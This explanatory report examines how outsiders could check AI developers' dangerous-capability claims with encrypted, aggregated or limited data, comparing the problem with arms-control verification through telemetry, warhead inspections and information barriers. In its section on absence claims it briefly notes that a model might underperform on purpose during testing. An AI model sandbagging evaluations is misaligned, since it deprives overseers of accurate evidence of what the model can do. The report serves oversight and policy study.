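# Whether encrypted, aggregated or limited data can verify AI developers' dangerous-capability claims

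## What does a dangerous-capability claim say, and what would its author keep secret?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models, which are programs that write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before releasing a new model, these companies test it for *dangerous capabilities*, meaning abilities that could help somebody cause large-scale harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. They then publish a statement about what they found. The companies do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described in November 2026, and keep much of the evidence private.

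In *reduced-disclosure reporting*, a developer gives outsiders encrypted, aggregated, redacted or sampled data, which is more than asking them to take its word but less than full access. The party that makes the claim is the *prover* and the party that checks it is the *verifier*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" narrowly, to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring what a system or a company is like. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This requires claims precise enough to check, which are harder to get than one might expect.

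Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 12% on a private test of 200 tasks, against a danger threshold of 50%. The form of this claim is not unusual.

### Weights, tests, thresholds and elicitation

A model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and afterwards they determine how it responds to any text. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further, without the developer's permission. The file contains no readable list of the model's abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes still do not know afterwards.

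The cheapest capability test is an exam. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes the method, in which a program marks the model's answers to hundreds of questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's survey of current practice, also covers more demanding tests. Developers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they already judged safe. They may test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think stands between an amateur and real harm, such as following a laboratory procedure. Or they may simulate most of an attack by giving novices a harmless version of the whole sequence, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how many succeed. Simulations are the most realistic of these tests, but they are so expensive that a company may not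 manage one for every model. The 200 tasks in the imaginary report could belong to any of these tests, and the reader learns only that the model completed 24 of them.

Developers first write a danger threshold in words. Several have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A test yields a percentage, so the developer has to decide which percentage matches the words, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the hardest parts of the work. The developer can calibrate against human experts, assuming that a novice who performs far below expert level even with the model's help still cannot succeed, or it can ask specialists for a judgement and add a safety margin. The 50% threshold in the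 example is the developer's choice under either method, and the same 24 completed tasks would have put the model over a 10% threshold.

A test result also depends on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the best a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, connect it to a command line or the internet, generate several answers and keep the best, or use a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated attempts. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Developers also train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, so a model can score near zero on a weapons test because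 it declined to answer. Testers therefore prefer a "helpful-only" version that lacks this training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a test result that misses a dangerous ability the model has.

### Four claims in one sentence

The developer in the example makes only one explicit claim, that its model completed 24 of 200 tasks. This is a *score claim*, meaning a stated result on a stated test. To check it, a verifier would want the tasks, the model's answers and the marking rule, plus some assurance that the developer didn't run the test ten times and report the lowest score, which makes the model look safest. All of this exists as computer files. If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage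 points, so the model's success rate on the whole pool, tested the same way, is probably between 7% and 17%. Chance in the selection of tasks would therefore not hide a success rate above 50%.

Readers will also take the words "its model" to mean that the model tested is the model in use, and the developer presumably expects them to. To check this implied *identity claim*, a verifier would need a fingerprint of the weights from the test and another from the running service, and would have to know whether the surrounding software matched as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that a developer might swap versions because what makes a system sell can differ from what makes it do well in an audit. It gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an emissions test from signs such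 as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is under way and runs the system itself.

The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one without any intent to deceive. Some developers are exploring ways to test a snapshot saved during training and then use automated measures to show that later changes were small, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable. Because companies keep changing their systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Still, Bucknall and colleagues consider identifying the version one of the easier problems. A developer could give each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing else about it.

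The mention of a threshold brings in an *absence claim*, that the model lacks the dangerous capability. That 12 is less than 50 is arithmetic. That the model couldn't help anyone carry out an attack is an inference, and a long one. *Safety Cases* (2024), which calls this an inability argument, sets out the steps:

- A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the AI itself could cause unacceptable harm.
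- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them can't carry out those plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them.
- That kind of training reliably brings out what a model can do.
- The model will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is good enough at thinking up attacks to compete with real users and with the AI.

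The 12% score is evidence for only one of the six steps, that the model fails the proxy tasks, and only if the developer trained the model for those tasks first. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might justify the main assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model, though less easily if those people work for a nation-state. When the danger is the model acting on its own, they find it unclear how anyone could currently show that testers had reached the limit of its abilities, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

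The test set-up alone can change a score substantially. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely and the sample held only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, a far larger increase in the budget added almost nothing. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), one model's accuracy on the same tasks ranged from 56% to 84% when only the scaffold changed. None of these tests measures dangerous capabilities, and neither effect alone would close the 38-point gap between 12% and 50%. But a developer who gives the score without the set-up has made a claim about what *Frontier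 Lag* (2026) calls "a testing configuration", and the reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model.

The developer also implies, by not mentioning any other model, that the report includes every model and use it should. This is a *coverage claim*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that companies first deploy their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months, before a possible public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. To check coverage, a verifier would need a list of every model the company runs, with each model's uses and test results, and some reason to think the list is complete. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires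 developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they should disclose about the deployments themselves.

Absence and coverage are the hardest claims to check because they are claims that something doesn't exist. An absence claim is false if any prompt, tool or further training would lift the model past 50%, and a coverage claim is false if the developer has a stronger model on another server. A score, or a match between two versions of a model, leaves a record that a verifier can use to settle the question if given access. For absence and coverage, a verifier has to search for counterexamples. Failing to find one is strong evidence only if the search was thorough, and the developer controls most of the places where a verifier would need to look.

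### What each side wants to keep private

Gathering this evidence means examining information that the developer or another party has reason to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues list what both sides would protect. A developer guards its weights most closely, since a thief who copies them has the model. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading commercial model at tens of millions of dollars. The developer also guards the model's architecture and its training methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better architectures and methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor who learned them would save a substantial amount of money. Training data can include customers' private content, which data-protection law may forbid the developer to pass on. The developer may also withhold how it runs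 the model in service and how its safeguards work, because details of a safeguard help people get around it.

Companies also have less respectable motives for secrecy. Keeping training data secret helps a company defend itself against copyright claims, as Bucknall and colleagues observe. A company could also attract regulators by admitting that it runs models internally with little human oversight. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. An outsider usually can't tell from a refusal alone whether the company has a legitimate reason for it.

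An outside evaluator has its own secrets, chiefly its unpublished test questions. Once these leak into training data, a model's answers show little about what it can work out for itself. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers. Other questions are hazardous to release, and a government evaluator may draw on classified material. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may require such knowledge to operate. He adds that a prover who knows the questions in advance can teach to the test.

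Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem, and if P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. If an outside evaluator wrote the 200 tasks in the example, it would need to know exactly which model it tested, but the developer might prefer to keep the version vague. The developer would want assurance that the evaluator stayed within agreed bounds, and the easiest way to get it would be to see the tasks. Current practice mostly favours the developer, because the evaluator queries the model through a connection the developer operates and has to trust that nobody logs the questions.

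### Encrypted, aggregated and limited data

With *encrypted* data, the verifier either receives something it can't read but can still use for checking, or sees only the result of a computation on hidden data. A simple example is a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data in advance without revealing it. Before the test, the developer computes a short string from the model's weights and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, but if the developer later presents a different file as the model it tested, that file's string won't match the published one. Harack describes a more ambitious method, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other sees only the answer but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data.

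*Aggregated* data are totals and averages, such as the 12%. That figure summarizes 200 results without showing which 24 tasks the model completed. They might be the 24 easiest, or 24 that make up a complete attack when done in order. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could also report internal use in aggregate, by publishing the share of their internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month.

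*Limited* data are real records with parts missing. The developer may black out passages (redaction), or the verifier may see only some of the records (sampling), such as full transcripts for 20 of the 200 tasks. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish redacted or summarised reports while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from within. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the conditions for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Other limits apply before anyone writes a report, so they don't appear in it as redactions. In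 Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

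## Why does checking a claim expose secrets?

OpenAI's limits on Apollo resemble those that governments place on weapons inspectors, and for similar reasons. The evidence that would settle a claim is often next to something its owner wants to hide, and sometimes the evidence is itself the secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives an example from drug development. A prospective partner who wants to test a new molecule independently needs a sample, but the sample reveals the trade secret.

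*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of exposure. In the first, the information that proves compliance is itself dangerous to reveal. A state that discloses the locations of its military bases so that others can confirm none holds a banned weapon also gives its rival a list of targets. No inspection method can remove that problem. The second kind is incidental, and better tools can reduce it. Inspectors who come to look at one battleship also see the rest of the naval base, and may carry away dust on their shoes. Both kinds occur with AI. In the transcript of a biological-weapons test, the passages that best show what the model can do are also the ones nobody should publish. Customers' private messages in a usage log, by contrast, are incidental to most safety questions.

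### A minimum and a maximum of openness

Rivals who agreed to limit their weapons would both save money, and either could calm the other's fear of cheating by letting it look around. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do so. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. An agreement that depends on inspections survives only if the level of openness meets two conditions:

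- Inspectors must be likely enough to notice cheating that cheating doesn't pay. This "transparency requirement" sets a minimum.
- Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its forces, than keep the agreement. This "security requirement" sets a maximum.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the minimum can exceed the maximum. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. For the inspected state, keeping the agreement is worth 10, cheating undetected is worth 40, and getting caught cheating is worth 0. Cheating is therefore worth 40 × (1 − *t*) on average, so deterring it requires *t* to be at least 0.75. For the inspecting state, the agreement is worth 12. More thorough inspections also reveal more about where to strike, so suppose an attack using that information is worth 20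 × *t*. The inspecting state would then rather attack once *t* exceeds 0.6. No value of *t* keeps both states in the agreement, and at 0.7 both would gain by breaking it. If inspections revealed less, so that an attack was worth only 15 × *t*, the maximum would rise to 0.8, and any *t* between 0.75 and 0.8 would work.

In Coe and Vaynman's own model, the states bargain over many rounds, and the inspected state can shut out the inspectors before it starts to arm. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which favors inspection. Surprisingly, it implies that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose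 nothing by signing.

One of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use those inspections in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. Iraq's motives were mixed, since it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. But the case supports the earlier point that a company's refusal does not, by itself, show what it is hiding.

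The width of the acceptable range depends partly on what else an inspector would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and happens in a few large plants. A state could assemble weapons quickly and on a small scale at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to enter places full of unrelated secrets. An AI developer's claims differ in a similar way. A verifier may need little more than an arbitrary ID to check that the tested model is the one in use, but it might have to look through servers that also hold customer data and unreleased products to check that the company has no stronger model.

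The parallel with states is imperfect because the inspector in the model is itself the rival and can't commit to not exploiting what it sees. An auditor works under contract and has no military force, so a developer can probably show it more than one hostile state could safely show another. The amount is still limited, because thieves can steal an auditor's files and a regulator that learns of a fault may act on it.

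### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this conflict worse than others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical features of the military and civilian versions, whether they are developed differently, how states deploy them, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement, which lowers the maximum.

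Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Several changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, including ones with intrusive inspections |
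| High | High | 16 | Warships | Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or restricted access |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s are an example. The Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It said that inspections close enough to tell the difference would disclose too much. Five cases is a small group, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome, since politics also contributed to these failures.

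Their data set leaves out anything that can only be a component of a weapon, such as a microprocessor, so it has no entry for a computing cluster. Applied to AI models, their criteria suggest that the models fall in the dead zone. A dangerous model and a harmless one are both files of numbers, and developers make them with the same chips and methods. The same model may serve a student or an attacker, and converting it from one use to the other takes a new prompt or some further training. Integration is high because one general-purpose model can write software for a bank and analyse documents for a ministry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI models with two Soviet missiles that looked identical but that inspectors could tell apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement would reveal an AI model's harmful capability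 before it does damage.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to see. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips draws a lot of power and needs cooling, so it is hard to hide completely. But the same machines may run commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. A verifier outside the site can learn that it exists and roughly how large it is. To find out what it computes, the verifier needs records that could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or how a leading laboratory organises its work.

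Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union's space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed over American demands for inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets rather than to better satellites. AI developers could perhaps make their systems easier to tell apart too, for instance by giving each version a verifiable identity, but this would not show which version is dangerous.

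### How limits on data can feed doubt

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that attempts to manage the conflict can make it worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Each side restricts its data because it worries about what they will reveal, and this increases the other side's doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the original fear of spying.

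Better analysis can extract more evidence of compliance from the same data, but it also extracts more of the other information the data contains. Daley points out that a sequence of aggregate reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst can combine this information with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific publications. The inspected side also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from the data it hands over today.

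Daley argues from incentives and does not measure how strong any of the links are. The loop need not continue forever. A party that releases less data also gives analysts less to work with, so the outcome depends on whether their ability to infer secrets improves faster than their ability to detect violations. Still, something like the first half of the loop appears in the dispute over OpenAI's assessors, where one complaint about a programme meant to reassure people concerns the messages the assessors cannot read.

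To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. A monitoring system should make it technically and institutionally possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough. Daley wants a technical body to state in advance what each mechanism can reveal, and then test for leaks when somebody repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data. He calls it conjecture whether monitoring of advanced computing could meet this standard against a hostile state.

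### Measuring what an answer gives away

The information that such tests disclose can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), on software that approves AI agents' actions, describes a payment check that discloses only whether the recipient is on an approved list, which is one bit. A second check discloses the internet domain to which a message is going. The domain of a large public email provider reveals almost nothing, but over many messages, the domains show which organisations the sender deals with.

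The developer in the earlier example, whose model completed 24 of 200 tasks, faces the same problem. If a verifier may ask only whether the score is below 50%, the developer reveals one bit and keeps the exact score private. If the verifier may choose a new cut-off each time, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to find the exact score, because they can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 possibilities and there are only 201 possible scores. Averages published regularly can also leak information. A competitor might infer when a new model had come into use from a sudden jump in the monthly computing share that Charnock and colleagues proposed publishing.

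Accurate answers can still reveal secrets. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for debate, a form of oversight in which AI systems argue over a question and face cross-examination. As an accurate transcript grows, it can disclose a substantial amount of hidden information, and a decision to end the exchange early can also be revealing. The paper therefore recommends tracking the total information disclosed as well as the quality of decisions.

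Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure in verification, which measured leakage in six bounded tasks and found ways to reduce it. He does not think this shows that a whole inspection regime could filter out secrets. Rules about what one channel may carry cannot limit what an intelligence agency infers from its other sources.

### Whether new tools can widen the range

Harack is more hopeful, and argues that new tools could let governments and companies prove that they follow rules on AI while keeping their secrets. This may matter a great deal, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

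Remote sensing raises the chance of detection without anyone's permission. Vaynman notes that satellites already photograph a rival's bases, so an agreement that relies on those photographs exposes nothing new. Cryptography could reduce what a given amount of access reveals, as in the numerical case's change from 20 × *t* to 15 × *t*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind some of them.

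These proposals assume that the sensors catch what matters. Satellite images can show a building but not the abilities of a model inside it. Measuring electricity use gets somewhat closer, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that it sets a tight limit on hidden computing only if the verifier adds assumptions about what the hidden work is, and that no verifier can do this today. Fingerprints cover only the wires that have taps. New technology can also make concealment easier, and Vaynman points out that an agreement then needs more openness.

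Both sides must also be able to trust the equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid depending on any one chip by having each side provide computers it trusts, repeat the declared work on them and compare the results. Even sound equipment may not reassure the inspected side, because its owner might have to reveal how it works to prove that it collects only the agreed data. Vaynman therefore asks that control over information be demonstrable as well as technically possible.

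Filtering also requires knowing which information would show compliance. This is fairly clear when a developer claims that a model got a certain score, but much less clear when it claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability. MIRI describes the science of evaluations as still in its early stages, with AI capabilities outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A cryptographic system can hide everything except the answer to an agreed question, but the parties first need a question whose answer would show that the capability is absent.

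## How did arms-control treaties verify with encrypted, aggregated or limited data?

Arms-control negotiators usually had a specific question to answer, because their treaties dealt with things that people can count or weigh. They could agree that a country would keep no more than a certain number of missiles, and then argue about how much evidence each side had to hand over. Limited data sometimes gave both sides confidence for years, but in Iraq inspectors visited regularly and still missed a weapons programme.

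### Encrypted missile tests

Engineers seldom recover a missile intact after a test flight, so its instruments radio their readings to the ground as it flies. These readings, called *telemetry*, include the missile's acceleration, its temperatures and when its stages separate. A rival with suitable antennas can also record them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, analysts can use telemetry to estimate the missile's launch weight and its *throw-weight*, which is the combined weight of the warheads and other equipment at the front end. They can also count how many times the missile manoeuvred to release a warhead.

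In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which let each of them test one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile and modernise old types if the changes were small. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so each side checked the other by *national technical means*, the treaty's term for satellites, radar and listening posts that a state operates from outside the other's territory. Telemetry would help tell a modernised missile from a new one, but both sides wanted to be able to encrypt it. The treaty's text, printed in the National Academies' *SALT II Treaty*, therefore allows encryption except when it impedes verification.

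The treaty did not list the readings that verification required, so each country decided for itself what it could encrypt in its own tests. According to *SALT Shakers*, an article on the dispute, a more specific rule would have revealed American intelligence capabilities. Listing the readings the United States needed would have shown Soviet engineers which ones it could intercept and use. An AI evaluator that won't show a developer its test questions has a similar problem.

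*Two Sticking Points of SALT* reports that American negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call". The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more data from about 1981, and the United States protested. The two sides also disagreed over whether a Soviet missile, the SS-25, was a second new type, which SALT II banned, or a modernised old one, which it allowed. Encryption hid some of the data that might have settled the dispute. Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty, which the United States had never ratified, in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the encryption itself among the violations he cited, along with the SS-25 and an excess of missiles and bombers.

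Unencrypted data might not have shown whether a new Soviet missile stayed within the treaty's limit either. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critic's paper, says that the United States reportedly knew the volumes of existing Soviet missiles only to within about 10%, while the treaty allowed an increase of 5%. If analysts put an old missile's volume at 100 cubic metres, give or take 10, they can't tell whether a new version that measures 105 has grown at all. The paper also says that, before heavy encryption began, analysts took more than two years to establish the characteristics of one missile, the SS-19.

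START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, required each side to broadcast all its measurements from almost every flight test. Neither side could encrypt or jam them, send them in a narrow beam, or store them in a capsule that the missile ejected. Each side also had to hand over recordings. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* set a deadline of 65 days for the tapes and let the receiving side buy playback equipment, spare parts and training. If a tape was incomplete or too poor to use, the sender had 45 days to explain why or supply a new copy.

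The protocol still let the sender withhold much of the information. A telemetry tape holds long series of numbers, which are hard to interpret without knowing what each instrument measured. The sender had to describe the format of nearly all the data. But it had to name the measurements, and supply the factors for converting them into physical units, only where they were needed to determine the missile's acceleration, the times at which its parts separated, and the release of its re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads. These were the quantities that mattered for the treaty's limits. This is only a partial precedent for Daley's "filterability", because the receiving side could still try to guess what the unnamed instruments measured.

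START I also kept some encryption legal. Each side could use it on retired missiles, and in up to two flight tests a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. SALT II had let the tester judge what it could hide, whereas START I specified the missiles, the number of tests and the part of the flight for which encryption was allowed.

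New START, signed in 2010, set no limit on throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on each missile rather than the most that type had carried in tests. The US State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) therefore describes telemetry as unnecessary for verifying the treaty. Russia had also resisted a full exchange, because it was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so the same rule would have revealed more about Russia. The two sides agreed to share data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. Each side chose which of its own launches to share. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, a party could hide the data from any launch it did not plan to share.

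A verifier can't conclude much about the remaining launches from a sample that the prover picked. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal complained that the parties had agreed on only one exchange for the year, and predicted that Russia would share data from ageing missiles rather than new ones. Letting the prover choose did little harm to verification, because the exchange was a gesture of openness and none of the treaty's limits depended on the data. An AI developer that publishes transcripts it selected makes a similar gesture, but readers may take the transcripts as evidence about the whole test.

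### Counting warheads under covers

To make New START's limits verifiable, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and serial numbers and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Inspectors arrived at a missile base at short notice, picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like. START I had let the host shield the whole front end of the missile, provided the inspectors could see that it held no more warheads than declared, so they might learn only an upper limit.

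The annual quota of short-notice inspections fell from 28 under START I to 18 under New START, but the Congressional Research Service considers the two quotas roughly equivalent because ten of the 18 visits combined tasks that had previously needed separate inspections. The number of Russian sites open to inspection had also fallen, from 60 to perhaps 34, so the quota allowed about 0.53 visits per site, up from 0.47. Ten missile counts a year could not establish how many warheads Russia had in total, but they gave Russia a reason not to overload any missile, since it could not know which one the inspectors would pick.

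The inspections were less able to catch missiles that Russia left out of the database. Under START I, American monitors outside the factory at Votkinsk had counted mobile missiles as they came out. New START ended this monitoring, and critics pointed out that Russia itself supplied the serial numbers, so the United States could not confirm that each was unique. American officials replied that they could build on 15 years of counts under START I. Russia was also adding only six or seven missiles a year, while the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s, so extra missiles would be harder to hide.

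In both treaties, the Congressional Research Service notes, inspections served to confirm information that the parties already had from national technical means, such as satellites, and from each other's declarations. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The inspections and notifications stopped, and Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls what remained a "hollow shell". Even so, a State Department report from January 2026, a month before the treaty ended, estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. If the United States had relied on Russian declarations alone, it would have had little basis for any estimate.

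### Warheads behind an information barrier

A cover also hides whether the object beneath it is a warhead. This matters little when a treaty limits deployed warheads, because a dummy counts toward its owner's limit. But a state that promises to dismantle warheads could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. An inspector then has to examine the object itself, and its design is among the host's most closely guarded secrets.

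From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the initiative's measuring system with *information barriers* its most notable contribution. In a typical system of this kind, a detector reads the radiation from a closed container. A computer in a sealed housing compares the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a display shows the inspector only a pass or fail for each threshold.

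Both sides then have to trust the computer. If the host built it, a hidden switch might turn the light green whatever the container holds, and if the inspector built it, it might store the secret readings. Mayhew and colleagues list how to authenticate equipment among the questions still unresolved when the initiative lost political momentum. By then the parties had worked out possible approaches only for plutonium. A pass also doesn't prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any lump with the right composition and mass meets the thresholds.

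A different approach is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a way to do this in which the measurement never records the secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Most are computations on digital data, but this one uses neutrons. Because neutrons pass through some parts of a warhead more easily than others, detectors behind it would normally record an image of its interior. The protocol cancels that image in five steps:

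1. The host presents the reference warhead and a second object that it says is identical.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two sets of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets suspended in a gel, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a lasting bubble. The host gives each detector a hidden starting number of bubbles, equal to an agreed total minus the number that a genuine warhead should add at that position.
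3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.
4. A neutron source irradiates both objects, and the neutrons that get through add bubbles to the detectors.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should show the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Here is an example with invented numbers, three detector positions and an agreed total of 1,000:

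| Position | Hidden starting count | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Altered object adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,150 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees 1,000 at every position behind the genuine warhead. Anyone could have predicted that result, so it reveals nothing about the design. The altered object lets too many neutrons through at position B, perhaps because someone has removed material there.

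The random choice in the third step stops the host from adjusting the detectors to suit a fake. Suppose the host prepares one set for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake. The host escapes detection only if the inspector puts each set behind the object it suits, a one in two chance. If the two sides repeat the procedure with newly prepared detectors, the chance of escaping every time falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds and below 1 in 1,000 after ten.

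Neutron counts also vary by chance. For an average of 1,000, the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32, so a count of 1,150 is nearly five standard deviations too high, while a difference of 20 could easily be chance. This variation could also leak the secret. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in one detector and 500 in another, only the neutrons that came through the object would vary, and the totals would fluctuate less behind its denser parts. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could reconstruct the image from the fluctuations. The host therefore has to give the starting counts the same kind of randomness, so that the totals fluctuate equally everywhere.

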